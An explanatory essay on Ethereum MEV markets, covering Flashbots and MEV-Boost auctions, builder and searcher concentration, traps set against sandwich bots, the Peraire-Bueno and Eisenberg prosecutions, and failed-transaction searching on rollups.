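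Flashbots launched its auction in January 2021, and a miner produced the first block with it on February 11. *A Flash(bot) in the Pan* (Weintraub, Ferreira Torres et al., 2022) describes how the auction worked. Searchers submitted bundles with sealed bids, as they do now, but to miners instead of builders. The bundles went first to a relay operated by Flashbots, which protected miners from being flooded with junk, and then to miners running a modified version of the standard node software. The miners chose the bundles that paid them most and had to run each one whole and in the given order.

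This design addressed the waste of the fee wars, in which losing bots still paid for failed transactions. A losing bundle never reaches a block, so it costs its sender nothing and takes up no space there. Flashbots also aimed to make MEV easier to measure, open it to people without expensive equipment, and spread its profits more widely.

Flashbots depended on trust, because miners could read the bundles and copy the trades in them. It approved each miner and searcher individually and threatened to ban any miner who altered a bundle. Such a threat is practical when there are few participants, and no more than 55 miners produced Flashbots blocks in any month of the study.

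### Who gained from the new auction

Miners adopted the software quickly. Those using it had 61.7 percent of Ethereum's computing power by March 2021 and 97.6 percent by May. For these figures, Weintraub and colleagues counted all of a miner's power if the miner had produced even one block with a bundle that month. Flashbots' own estimate was lower, at 74.5 percent. The share of blocks that contained bundles peaked at 60.6 percent in July 2021.

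The paper suggests that miners joined to make up for income they lost in August 2021, when Ethereum began destroying part of each fee. Nearly all of them had joined by May, so the lost income can't be the whole explanation, though they may have been preparing for it.

The researchers found 1,020,044 sandwich attacks from May 2020 to March 2022, 48 percent of which went through Flashbots. The 48 percent figure understates the shift because the first nine months came before the first Flashbots block. For the last four months, the researchers also recorded the public mempool themselves. In that period, 81 percent of attacks went through Flashbots, 13 percent through other private channels, and fewer than 6 percent through the public mempool.

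The division of the money also changed:

| Average profit per sandwich attack | Outside Flashbots | Through Flashbots |
|---|---|---|
| Miner | 0.048 ETH | 0.125 ETH |
| Searcher | 0.13 ETH | 0.02 ETH |

After the move to private channels, miners earned 2.6 times as much per attack, while searchers earned about 85 percent less. Daian and colleagues had expected roughly this result from sealed bids.

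The comparison doesn't prove that sealed bids caused the whole change. The attacks outside Flashbots include those from before it existed, when fewer bots may have been competing. Nearly every large miner joined within five months, so there was no comparable group still using the old system.

Sealed bundles did not protect searchers from their own mistakes. Weintraub and colleagues found that 7,666 sandwich attacks through Flashbots, 1.6 percent of them, lost the searcher money, about $378,000 in total. They blame faulty contracts written by the searchers. People with fewer resources, whom Flashbots had hoped to bring into MEV, could least afford these losses.

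### From miners to validators

Ethereum replaced miners with validators in September 2022. Flashbots could vet a few dozen mining pools, but it could not vet many thousands of mostly anonymous validators. MEV-Boost made vetting unnecessary because a validator commits to a block before seeing its contents.

MEV-Boost was also meant to protect small validators. Assembling a valuable block takes specialist software and good connections to searchers, which a large company could pay for but somebody running a single validator at home could not. If large companies earned more from every block, small validators would have a reason to hand over their deposits to those companies. MEV-Boost lets even the smallest validator auction its turn to builders and collect the market price.

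The specialist work still favours large firms, but those firms are now builders. Between August 2023 and March 2025, Beaverbuild built about 39 percent of all Ethereum blocks, Titan 29 percent and rsync 13 percent, based on block counts in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu et al., 2025). By May 2026 Titan alone was building around half, according to *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (Sarenche and Liu, 2026).

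Validators still rely on relays to handle unpublished blocks honestly and securely. In 2023, attackers used a flaw in a relay to take money from sandwich bots.

### Arbitrage with half of the trade off the ledger

Many of the most valuable transactions in these blocks are arbitrage trades between a DEX and a conventional crypto exchange such as Binance. Prices on Binance move continuously, while a DEX's prices can change only when a new block arrives. If ether rises on Binance between two blocks, the first searcher to trade in the next block can buy it on the DEX at the old price and sell it on Binance.

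The ledger shows only the purchase, so Wu and colleagues had to infer which trades were arbitrage and what they earned. They looked for trades that had never appeared in the public mempool, were the first in their direction in a DEX pool, and exchanged two tokens both listed on a major conventional exchange. They excluded trades that looked like other kinds of MEV or came from bots serving ordinary users.

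To estimate revenue, the researchers valued each trade at Binance's prices at half-second intervals, up to ten seconds after the block was due. For each searcher, they found the moment when its median trade was worth the most. They assumed the searcher usually began selling on Binance at that moment, because its sales would then push the price against it. The estimated revenue is the value of the tokens the searcher received minus the value of those it gave up, both at that moment's prices.

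Suppose a searcher buys 10 ETH on a DEX for $30,000, and ETH is trading at $3,003 on Binance at the chosen moment. The estimated revenue is $30. If the searcher pays $20 to the builder and $1 in base fees, its estimated profit is $9.

The method tends to overstate what each trade earned, because it ignores how the searcher's own sales affect the price it gets. It also applies one typical delay to all of a searcher's trades. On the other hand, it leaves out any trades the filters missed. Four of the 23 largest searchers showed no clear peak, perhaps because they held their tokens longer, so the researchers excluded them from the revenue figures.

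The remaining 19 searchers made 7,203,560 trades worth $241.7 billion and earned an estimated $233.8 million in revenue, or about $32 per trade and 0.1 percent of the amount traded. Three searchers received 73 percent of the revenue over the whole period and about 90 percent by early 2025. The number of these trades per day rose more than sevenfold while competitors left the market.

### Searchers that belong to builders

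The largest searchers kept less of each dollar than some smaller ones. Wintermute and SCP are known trading operations, while Kayle and Shen are labels the researchers gave to searchers they couldn't identify.

| Searcher | Estimated revenue | Paid to builders | Share paid | Estimated profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | $71.4 million | $47.1 million | 66% | $24.3 million |
| SCP | $71.1 million | $57.4 million | 81% | $13.7 million |
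| Kayle | $28.3 million | $16.0 million | 57% | $12.3 million |
| Shen | $18.1 million | $6.3 million | 35% | $11.8 million |

SCP's revenue was almost four times Shen's, but its profit was only slightly higher because it paid out so much of that revenue. It did so because much of the money went to beaverbuild, a builder integrated with it. Wintermute had the same arrangement with rsync. Both searchers typically handed over nearly 90 percent of their revenue in blocks built by their own partners. A builder with that money can offer validators more for the right to fill a block, which gets the searcher's trades onto the ledger.

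Searchers can also make exclusive deals with builders they don't belong to. Kayle was a minor searcher until June 2024, when it began to grow rapidly and to pay Titan large sums. Titan's share of blocks rose over the same months, and Rsync's had fallen below 5 percent by September 2024. Wu and colleagues found that Titan tended to win more blocks on days after Kayle sent more of its trading volume through Titan, and that Kayle tended to send more of its volume through Titan on days after Titan won more blocks. They read this as a feedback loop in which each helped the other grow.

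These correlations are consistent with an exclusive deal, but the terms of any such deal are private. Another searcher, labelled Graves, sent all its trades to Titan and apparently paid twice what those trades earned. It would probably not keep doing this unless it got some of the money back, and a refund paid elsewhere would not appear on the ledger. If refunds are common, the table understates the profits of searchers with such deals and overstates the builders' profits.

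Builders keep part of their revenue and pass the rest on to validators. Over the 19 months, Titan's winning bids came to $266.8 million and it kept $92.4 million, the highest profit of the three builders. Beaverbuild bid $402.9 million and kept $66.7 million. Builders can also profit from a single trader's losses, as one did in July 2026 when a trader lost about $2 million on one trade.

### How a small advantage becomes a large one

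Sarenche and Liu argue that the auction itself concentrates rewards among searchers, even without exclusive deals. In their model, searchers differ in how many opportunities they notice and how efficiently they carry them out. Only the highest bidder is paid, so a searcher that is slightly better than its rivals can win nearly every time.

Suppose two searchers spot the same arbitrage. After costs, one would make $100 from it and the other $95. If both bid the same fraction of these amounts, the first always wins and the second earns nothing, even though it could have made almost as much from the trade. The second may eventually give up, and the first would then have less reason to bid high.

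The proposed alternative still runs the best code but shares the reward by the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution over every order in which the parties could have joined. In the example, neither searcher can earn anything without the validator, so the formula gives the validator about $66, the better searcher $18 and the other $16. The proposal then adjusts these amounts for security.

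If the runner-up is paid, a searcher could enter slightly worse copies of its own code under other names and collect several shares. The proposal limits how many entries can share a reward. Above that limit, it switches to a less generous rule and destroys the leftover money. Sarenche and Liu prove that suitable settings make such copying unprofitable in their model, and they use data on Ethereum arbitrage to choose realistic values. The model leaves out trades that depend on conventional exchanges, the kind Wu and colleagues found to be so concentrated.

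### Validators who wait

MEV-Boost also gave validators a reason to publish their blocks late. Builders can keep raising their bids while a validator waits, because new transactions arrive and prices on conventional exchanges change. Delaying a block to collect a higher bid is called a timing game.

Waiting is risky because other validators vote early in each 12-second slot, and a block that reaches too few of them in time may drop out of the chain. Suppose a block would earn its validator 0.100 ETH now and 0.103 ETH a second later. Waiting is profitable if it raises the chance of losing the block by less than 0.003 / 0.103, or about 3 percent. A validator with fast connections can wait longer at the same risk, so timing games restore some of the advantage of size that MEV-Boost was supposed to remove.

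A validator deciding how long to wait for a better bid does not consider the cost to users whose private trades become exposed to sandwich bots if its block is discarded from the chain. Heimbach and colleagues counted these victims but did not establish how many of the discarded blocks were late because a validator had waited for a better bid.

### Less waste and less to see

Supporters of private channels can argue that they lower costs for everyone else, because bots no longer need to fill blocks with failed bids and their bidding no longer has to raise ordinary users' fees. Gas prices fell steeply in early April 2021, before either of the major changes to Ethereum's rules that spring and summer. Weintraub and colleagues suggest that Flashbots had split one auction into two, one for bots and one for everyone else.

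The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Gas prices rose again from September 2021, when nearly all miners were still running the Flashbots software. The researchers link the rise to searchers using Flashbots less, but other changes in demand could also have caused it. They also cite an earlier theoretical analysis that concluded Flashbots does not reduce congestion.

Critics objected to the system's purpose. One group, quoted in the same paper, called such services "theft", and the computer scientist Ed Felten described them as "a poorly designed tax on users." Flashbots answered that people would extract MEV anyway, so it was better to do it openly and with less damage. But bundles also made sandwich attacks safer for the attacker, and Weintraub and colleagues conclude that Flashbots increased the total number of MEV transactions.

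Flashbots published every bundle that miners included, while two rival private channels, Taichi and Eden, did not disclose which transactions they had handled. The researchers also found one account whose 30 private sandwich attacks all appeared in Flexpool's blocks, and another whose 121 all appeared in F2Pool's. They concluded that these mining pools were probably attacking users themselves.

Outsiders cannot record sealed bids the way Daian and colleagues recorded public ones, and even Flashbots' records omit losing bids, so it is now much harder to tell whether bots are competing, cooperating or staying away. The loss of visibility is therefore better documented than the fall in fees.

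The claim that extraction became more concentrated is harder to assess. Mining was already highly concentrated before Flashbots, and Weintraub and colleagues found that its concentration stayed about the same afterwards. Builders and exchange arbitrageurs clearly did become concentrated later, but private channels only partly explain this. Exchange arbitrage also requires a lot of capital and very fast connections, which would favour large firms under almost any auction.

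Private channels also shield many ordinary users from sandwich attacks, but those users have to trust the companies that receive their orders.

### Encrypted transactions and builders in the protocol

Weintraub and colleagues reject random ordering of each block's transactions as a way to prevent sandwich attacks without private channels. They estimate that a sandwich's three transactions would still land in the right order 25 percent of the time. The figure should be about 17 percent, because only one of the six possible orders is a sandwich. Their objection still holds, since an attacker could improve the odds by sending many copies of the transactions. Sarenche and Liu note that bots on fast chains already compete by submitting many speculative transactions.

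An encrypted mempool would instead hide what a transaction does until its place in the block is fixed. Elowsson, Florentine and Ma (2026), in *EIP-8184*, propose a version for Ethereum called LUCID. A user would send an encrypted transaction, and the network would commit to its position before anyone decrypted it. By then, a bot could no longer place a purchase in front of it. The team behind a competing design, described in *Hegotá Headliner Proposal*, argued that most users now avoid the public mempool because others can interfere with visible transactions. The team later backed LUCID.

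Encryption would still leave some details visible, such as a transaction's gas limit, that can give a bot clues about its purpose. Blind ordering would not stop arbitrage with conventional exchanges, because a searcher can compare prices without reading anybody's order. It would also prevent some useful activity, including auctions in which searchers pay users for the right to trade just after them.

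LUCID is still a draft, and its prospects worsened in December 2026. It depends on another proposal, FOCIL, which would let a committee of validators force a block to include specific transactions from the public mempool. According to The Block's *Ethereum aims for quantum-safe L1 by 2029 as Hegotá upgrade takes form* (2026), the Ethereum Foundation's researchers had rated FOCIL in September as essential to the Hegotá upgrade. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by Unchained, says that developers agreed on December 3 to remove it because they considered it too complex and wanted to focus on protecting Ethereum from quantum computers. The decision still needed formal approval the following week.

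In-protocol separation of builders and validators is much closer, as part of Glamsterdam, the upgrade before Hegotá. Basis Desk reports that developers rescheduled the postponed test for December 15 and tentatively planned to activate the upgrade on January 26, 2027. Separation would reduce validators' dependence on relays, but it would not stop one builder from winning half of the blocks. EtherWorld's *Hegotá Should Complete the Holy Trinity of Censorship Resistance* argues for adding encryption and FOCIL because builders could otherwise still choose which transactions to delay.

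## Traps that turned the bots' own rules against them

Private channels hide a sandwich bot's bundle from its rivals, but the bot still depends on whoever wrote the token it is buying, the validator proposing the block, and any contract it allows to spend its money. In 2021, 2023 and 2026, people in these positions worked out how sandwich bots recognize a good trade and offered them trades that looked good but would lose money.

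These traps exploited a gap in the bots' own rules, whereas bots in the earlier cases mostly profited from gaps in rules that other people had written. The bots' rules tested for something narrower than the lasting profit their owners wanted. Owners keep their code private, so outsiders have to infer a bot's tests from its behaviour.

### A token that delivered less than it recorded

A token on Ethereum is usually a smart contract that keeps a list of balances and updates it when somebody makes a transfer. Most tokens follow a common standard, so wallets and exchanges can handle a new one without anybody reading its code. The standard describes what each function should do, but a token's author can write functions with the same names that do something different.

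In early 2021 a developer set a trap for sandwich bots with a token called Salmonella. The token worked normally for its owner, but when anyone else traded it, it delivered only a tenth of the amount. Its transfer log still showed the full amount. The developer put the token in an exchange pool and placed orders for it with loose price limits, which made the orders look easy to exploit. A bot that tried to sandwich one of them paid in full for its first purchase, received a tenth of the tokens, and had little to sell. Its money stayed in the pool, where the developer could collect it.

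The bots had apparently checked the waiting order, its limit and the pool's pricing rule, but they assumed that a token transfers the amount it reports. The developer reportedly made about 100 ETH, then worth roughly $180,000, by exploiting this assumption.

A better trial run would probably have avoided this loss. If a bot had run both of its trades on its own computer and compared its actual balances before and after, it would have detected the shortfall. But a contract can read details of the block it is running in, so a token can still behave well in a trial and badly in a real block if the trial doesn't reproduce those details.

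### Eight decoys in April 2023

A sandwich bot cannot put its trades into a single all-or-nothing transaction, because someone else's trade has to run between them. It uses bundles instead, but Ethereum doesn't enforce the order of transactions in a bundle. A validator who saw the bundle before committing to the block could rearrange it, and the bots relied on the relay to prevent this.

Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers educated at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took about $25 million in about 12 seconds by exploiting a relay called Ultrasound. *Why the Falsified Fields Didn't Matter* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes the scheme, based on the court's opinion. The brothers placed eight bait transactions, and sandwich bots sent in bundles built around them. The brothers' validator then signed the header of the block that contained those bundles, but put zeros in two of the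 header's fields. Ultrasound did not check either field and released the block's contents, and the brothers replaced the bots' sequence with their own.

According to DL News, prosecutors said the brothers had switched a bait purchase to a sale. To see why this was so damaging, suppose a pool that charges no fee holds 1,000 tokens and 10,000 USDC. A bot spends 90,000 USDC and receives 900 tokens, expecting the bait order to push the price higher. Instead, the next order sells 900 tokens that the seller already owned. The pool returns to its starting balances, and the seller receives the 90,000 USDC the bot paid in. The bot could then sell its own 900 tokens for only about 4,700 USDC.

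Prosecutors showed the jury a real trade in which a bot paid $2.3 million in USDC and got back Shiba Inu tokens worth only $8.25. A bot would make such a purchase only if it predicted a profit from selling the tokens back moments later.

The bots had presumably checked that their bundles would make money in the order they specified, but they relied on nobody being able to see a bundle and still change the order. Ethereum takes part of a validator's deposit if it signs two different blocks for the same turn. But the whole deposit was then 32 ETH, worth less than $60,000, and the prize was more than 400 times as large.

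Soon afterwards the brothers disclosed a different exploit under the name Low Carb Crusader, as Toon (2026), in *Code is Law*, reports.

### Sixty-six imitation tokens

The third trap caught jaredfromsubway.eth, the best-known sandwich bot. Torpey cites research that linked it to about 70 percent of sandwich attacks on Ethereum from November 2024 to October 2025, so the public ledger held a long record of what it would respond to, which made it easy to study.

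According to the security firm Blockaid, whose analysis Torpey summarizes, an attacker created 66 counterfeit token contracts over several weeks in 2026. Some imitated the dollar-linked tokens USDC and USDT, and WETH, a form of ether that exchanges can handle like any other token. The attacker also set up sham pools that looked profitable to trade through. To trade through them, the bot had to let the attacker's helper contracts spend some of its tokens.

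Such permissions are routine on Ethereum. An exchange's contract often cannot take payment until the buyer authorizes it to withdraw up to a set amount. The permission lasts until the contract uses it up or the owner cancels it.

Suppose a bot lets a helper contract spend up to $10,000. If the contract spends all $10,000 during a trade, the permission is used up. If the trade goes through without the contract spending anything, the contract can still take $10,000 next week. The bot's balance may look equally healthy in both cases.

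The attacker's early routes were of the first kind, and the permissions seemed harmless. Later routes left some permissions unused. Once enough had built up, the attacker used them to take real WETH, USDC and USDT. The early trades may also have been cheap tests of which kinds of route the bot accepted.

The bot seems to have checked whether each route was profitable, but it assumed that a contract it had dealt with safely could not take its money later.

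Torpey estimates the loss at roughly $7.5 million. Antipov (2026), in *Главный криптопаразит попал в ловушку*, a Russian-language news item published a day later, reports more than $15 million. Antipov links to a post by the X account @jaredsmev, which Torpey had warned readers not to assume belonged to the bot's operator. Antipov also cites a CoinDesk report for where the money went, but that report gives the loss as $7.5 million. The higher figure could include wallets that the first count missed, but it could equally be an error or an exaggeration. The lower figure is better supported and is best read as a minimum.

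EigenPhi estimated that the average sandwich attack in October 2024 made a profit of $2.70. At that rate, a bot would need almost 2.8 million successful attacks to earn back even the lower figure of $7.5 million.

### What a trial run leaves out

A trial run answers a question about one step. If B(s) is the bot's balance when the ledger is in state s, the bot compares the state before its transactions, s₀, with the state just after them, s₁, and goes ahead if

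B(s₁) − B(s₀) > fees

The owner also has to worry about what other people can do next. A more cautious test would replace B(s₁) with the lowest balance those people could bring about:

min B(c(s₁)), over all c in C(s₁)

Here C(s₁) contains every sequence of moves that others could make after the bot acts, including no move. If a trade earns $50 after fees but leaves a $10,000 permission open, the first test shows a gain of $50 and the second a loss of $9,950. The trial run would have predicted the trade's profit correctly without detecting the risk from the open permission.

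In April 2023 the problem arose earlier. The bots may have calculated the results of their bundles correctly, but the state they had tested never came about, because the validator could still change the sequence of transactions before the block became final. This explanation fits Salmonella less well. Its victims seem to have miscalculated the immediate result, and a more accurate trial run might have prevented their losses.

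No bot could apply the cautious test in full, because other people's possible moves are practically unlimited and anyone holding a token can lose money if its price falls. Simpler rules would still have limited the losses, such as canceling unused permissions at the end of every trade, dealing only in familiar tokens, or capping the amount risked on one bundle.

These rules cost money, which may be why bots go without them. Cancelling a permission uses gas, and a bot that avoids unfamiliar tokens misses the memecoin trades that sandwich bots favour. A cap on each bundle would rule out the largest attacks. The most successful bots pay out nearly all their revenue to win a place in the block, so a bot that follows these rules can easily lose to one that doesn't. The rules would become profitable only when somebody set a trap, and by then the bot without them might have made money for years.

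### The prosecution of the Peraire-Bueno brothers

Prosecutors in Manhattan charged the brothers in May 2024. Toon lists the charges as wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, conspiracy to launder money, and conspiracy to receive stolen property. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, prosecutors said the brothers had plotted for months to tamper with the process that validates transactions. The defence said they had carried out a legitimate trading strategy.

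The trial lasted several weeks and ended in a mistrial in November 2025, after the jury failed to agree. Law360's *USA v. PERAIRE-BUENO* (2024), a running record of the case, notes that prosecutors wanted to retry the brothers in 2026. The defence asked the judge to acquit them instead or, failing that, to dismiss the indictment. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group, prepared a brief supporting that request. On November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers and closed the case.

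To prove wire fraud, prosecutors must show a material misrepresentation, meaning a falsehood that could influence the recipient's decision. Taking somebody's money by a trick is not enough. The prosecutors in this case proposed several misrepresentations, and Clarke accepted none of them.

One theory was that the brothers had posed as an honest validator. Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules* explains that this pose had supposedly duped the bots into trading with them. But it is hard to find a point at which the brothers claimed to be honest. Anyone who puts down a deposit can become a validator, without promising to respect the interests of sandwich bots. The crypto policy group Coin Center filed a brief on this point, *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno’s Objections to “Honest Validator” Theory*. Its author Peter Van Valkenburgh, quoted by Toon,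 feared that the theory would let the government "impose its own code of conduct on Ethereum validators".

Prosecutors also called the switched bait order a deception. James Peraire-Bueno's lawyer, Patrick Looby, replied that the bait transactions contained no promise about their position relative to others in the block, according to DL News. Ethereum also lets senders replace a pending transaction before it enters a block, as bots did dozens of times a minute during the fee wars. This helps the defence because it makes a pending order weak evidence of what its sender will do.

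### The falsified block data

The most concrete falsehood that prosecutors alleged was the signed header with two fields set to zero. They argued that this invalid signature had tricked the system into revealing the block. Clarke found that the false data "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", as Chowdhary quotes the opinion. The relay never checked those fields, so it would have released the contents whatever their values.

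In Chowdhary's summary of the reasoning, a lie cannot be material if nobody relies on it. The usual legal test is slightly broader, because a lie can be material if it could have influenced its target, even if it didn't. With a human target, a court may have to guess how the person might have reacted. No guess was needed here, because the relay's code never read the field, so the field's contents could not have affected what the relay did.

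The zeros probably did help the brothers in another way. They would have made the header invalid, so other computers on the network would have rejected the original block and left room for the brothers' replacement. Those computers would have correctly detected the fault, so this didn't require them to accept anything false.

Clarke also considered the setting, describing Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". According to Reuters, she contrasted it with a regulated market whose rules might have banned what the brothers did. The money laundering charge failed along with the fraud charges, because it depended on the money being the proceeds of fraud.

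The prosecution still had a serious case. Relays released blocks in exchange for a commitment, and the brothers gave one they had designed to be worthless, which resembles buying goods with a cheque written to bounce. Clarke acknowledged that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost's design, and the jury's deadlock means at least one juror was prepared to convict.

Clarke's reasoning also means that prosecutors lacked the misrepresentation they needed because the relay didn't check the header at all. If the relay had checked it badly and been fooled, they might have had one. That is awkward, since fraud law doesn't normally excuse a liar because the victim was careless. The best reply is that carelessness matters only after somebody has made a false statement to the victim, and Clarke found no statement that the relay or the bots could have acted on.

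In acquitting the brothers, Clarke decided only whether the trial evidence, read as favourably to the government as possible, could support the charges it had brought. She said she was not ruling on the morality of what they did, or on whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not invoked. The ruling does not bind other judges, and its emphasis on missing terms of use suggests that a case involving a relay or exchange with clear written terms might end differently. Prosecutors could also choose charges that don't depend on a lie, such as unauthorized access to a computer, though they would then have to show what counts as unauthorized in a system open to everyone.

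### Mango Markets and the state of the law

Clarke compared the case with that of Avraham Eisenberg, who in October 2022 took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform run by smart contracts. Eisenberg pushed up the price of a token with his own trades. The platform valued his holdings at the inflated price and let him borrow against them, which he did with no apparent intention of repaying. Like the bots, the contract checked a number at one moment and could not determine how the number had come about or whether it would last.

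A jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation in 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the convictions on May 23, 2025. The law firm WeirFoulds explains that two of them were vacated because New York was the wrong place to try them, since Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico. The judge acquitted Eisenberg of the third charge, wire fraud, because the evidence did not show that he had made any false representation to an automated contract.

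Prosecutors appealed in early 2026, arguing that the judge had "ignored critical evidence", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. The appeals court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. Eisenberg has also received a four-year prison sentence in an unrelated case.

The government could appeal in Eisenberg's case because a jury had convicted him, so a higher court could restore the verdict. The brothers' jury deadlocked. In *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional ban on trying someone twice for the same offence prevents the government from appealing when a judge acquits defendants after a deadlock, so the brothers' acquittal is almost certainly final. If the appeals court sides with the government against Eisenberg, its ruling could still make Clarke's reasoning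 less useful as a guide for later cases in New York.

Neither judge held that anything a contract permits is lawful. In October 2026, a jury in the same Manhattan courthouse took about two hours to convict a cybersecurity consultant of fraud and money laundering over a theft from a decentralized exchange, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*. Prosecutors said the consultant had exploited software bugs. Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told* reports that the defence told the jury the government could not show "whose fingers were on the keyboard". The verdict is therefore weak evidence of how a jury would respond to someone who admitted using the code and argued that the code allowed it.

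Using code exactly as written can probably still be fraud in the United States if the user also tells a material lie to a person or a program that acts on it. On that test, the June 2026 theft might be easier to prosecute than the brothers' scheme. The attacker made worthless tokens look like USDC and WETH, and the bot may have relied on the imitation when it granted its permissions. Prosecutors would need to know which features of the tokens the bot's software read, and the bot's owner might have to disclose the code to show them.

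## Failed transactions used as a search method on fast chains

The sandwich bots in those traps relied on incomplete checks. On newer, faster blockchains, many arbitrage bots skip the trial run and send a transaction that looks for a profitable trade while it executes. Usually it finds nothing, so they send another.

Most of the evidence comes from Base, Optimism and Arbitrum, three large rollups. On each, a single operator called the sequencer receives and orders the transactions. There is no public mempool, so a searcher learns of a trade that opens a price gap only after the trade is in a block. Base and Optimism produce a block every two seconds and Arbitrum about every quarter of a second, which leaves little time to work out a response.

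*To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026) compares the choice to that of two customers who want the same rare book. Alice waits for the shop's website to update, which happens every ten minutes, and then offers a large tip to be served first. Bob repeatedly queries the live inventory, which puts a load on the shop's system, and buys the book if it turns up.

*Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues, 2025) describes two transactions that called the same function of the same contract on Base. One read the prices in several pools and stopped without trading. The other made two trades that ended in a profit. The instructions sent to such contracts often contain almost no information. One contract made 51,864 trades, and all but about a thousand used the same two-byte input. That input could not have described each opportunity, so the contract must have found the trades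 itself.

### Cheaper attempts, and more of them

Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Blockspace Under Pressure*, model how many attempts bots will send. In the simplest case, anyone can send them, the block has room for all of them, and their order is random. Suppose a user's trade opens a price gap worth r, and bots send S attempts that cost c each. Only the first attempt after the user's trade can profit. Each attempt has a chance of 1/(S + 1) of being in that position, and bots keep adding attempts until the expected gain only just covers the cost:

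r / (S + 1) = c, so S = r/c − 1

If a price gap is worth $1 and each attempt to capture it costs one cent, bots send 99 attempts and spend 99 cents. If the cost falls to a tenth of a cent, they send 999 and still spend nearly the whole dollar. The lower fee produces about ten times as many failed transactions without increasing the bots' profit.

On March 13, 2024, an Ethereum upgrade called Dencun sharply reduced what rollups pay to post their data. Fees for users fell, and Base began raising its capacity. Wang and colleagues found that by June 2025, the gas used by searching bots on Base had grown 184-fold, while all other gas use had grown about 11-fold. The bots' growth rate is high partly because they started from a low level, but they also took about half of the capacity added through early 2025. Solmaz and colleagues found no consistent rise in other activity on Optimism despite the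 extra capacity. Fees and capacity changed at around the same time, so these figures can't separate their effects.

### Counting the attempts

Solmaz and colleagues studied the three rollups and Ethereum from August 2023 to May 2025. They looked for transactions that traded in a loop and ended with a profit, then counted all other transactions sent to the same contracts. In the first quarter of 2025, these contracts used 51 percent of all gas on Base, 55 percent on Optimism and 7 percent on Arbitrum, but paid only 23 percent of the fees on Base and 17 percent on Optimism.

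In *There Will Be Spam*, Pahari, Messias and Ferreira Torres (2026) began by searching for contract calls that changed no balance or stored value, apart from the fee. They found nearly 1.4 billion such calls made on Ethereum, Optimism and Base between September 2023 and July 2025. They also identified 20.5 million arbitrages by 14,262 bots, and about 95,000 liquidations, and determined which of the calls without effect had gone to those bots.

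| | Ethereum | Arbitrum | Optimism | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage contracts' DEX transactions that made a trade | 95.8% | 52.6% | 12% | 6.3% |
| Bots' attempts that completed an arbitrage or liquidation | 72% | not studied | 4.8% | 2% |
| Share of all transactions that changed nothing | 2.6% | not studied | 24% | 37% |

The first row comes from Solmaz and colleagues and the other two from Pahari and colleagues. The two studies' success rates differ partly because the first counted any trade, while the second counted only completed arbitrages and liquidations. Both studies show a wide gap in success rates between Ethereum, where private auctions keep most losing bids out of blocks, and the two rollups where attempts are cheapest.

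The counts in *There Will Be Spam* attribute about 68 percent of the transactions that changed nothing on Optimism, and 55 percent on Base, to bots that search by trial, although its abstract roughly swaps the two figures. Other causes include phishing and ordinary trades that missed their price limit.

Most of these bots lose money. When Pahari and colleagues counted fees for failed transactions as well as successful ones, the share of profitable bots fell from 82 to 28 percent on Base and from 60 to 24 percent on Optimism, but hardly changed on Ethereum. Arbitrage bots on Base that relied entirely on trial lost a combined 28 ETH over some 8.5 million successful trades. That loss is close to zero per trade, as the model predicts when anyone can join in. Bots that mixed planning with trial earned 1,437 ETH from arbitrage on the same chain.

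### How to recognize a bot that is still searching

Wu and Öz studied Base from June 2025 to February 2026. In that period, 4,365 bots completed 21.4 million arbitrages and made 985.6 million failed attempts. A failed attempt often doesn't reveal which trade the bot was after, so they classified bots by their successful arbitrages. For each bot in each week, they sampled up to 50 of these and retrieved a record of every call the bot's contract made. They then compared the pools the contract read before trading with the pools it traded in.

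The table classifies bots by which pools they read before trading. Targeted bots read none, so they chose their route before sending the transaction. Scanning bots read pools they don't go on to use, so they were still choosing during the transaction. Checking bots read only the pools they then trade in, which is ambiguous because they may be checking a plan or searching a very short list.

| | Targeted | Checking | Scanning |
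|---|---|---|---|
| Successful arbitrages | 7.67 million | 8.83 million | 4.87 million |
| Failed attempts | 23.6 million | 27.6 million | 934.3 million |
| Average success rate per bot | 42.5% | 18.5% | 4.6% |
| Average cost per success | 0.000095 ETH | 0.000045 ETH | 0.000253 ETH |

The average success rate gives a small bot the same weight as a large one. Across all their attempts combined, scanning bots succeeded about once in 193 tries. They made 23 percent of the successful arbitrages and 95 percent of the failed attempts. Failed attempts of all kinds used 21 percent of Base's gas, while successful arbitrages used 1.3 percent.

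The method assumes that a bot's failed transactions work the same way as its successful ones. That is plausible within a single week, because scanning requires different code from following a fixed route, but Wu and Öz could not check it for each transaction. *There Will Be Spam* uses a simpler test. A bot that has calculated a trade beforehand normally has to include the amount in its instructions, so the researchers searched the instructions for that amount.

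### Smaller slices of a block, July 2025

On July 7, 2025, Base introduced Flashblocks, which divide each two-second block into 200-millisecond slices. The early slices have little room, and a scanning transaction uses a lot of gas because it reads many pools. It may therefore not fit into the first slice after a price gap opens, and a transaction that uses less gas can take the trade.

The change favoured targeted bots. From the four weeks before the switch to the four weeks after, the number of active scanning bots fell from 782 to 157, while the number of targeted bots rose from 134 to 207. Most of the scanning bots disappeared rather than adapting. The 37 that remained had already been reading fewer pools than the others, and they cut back further, from a median of 39 reads per trade to 12.

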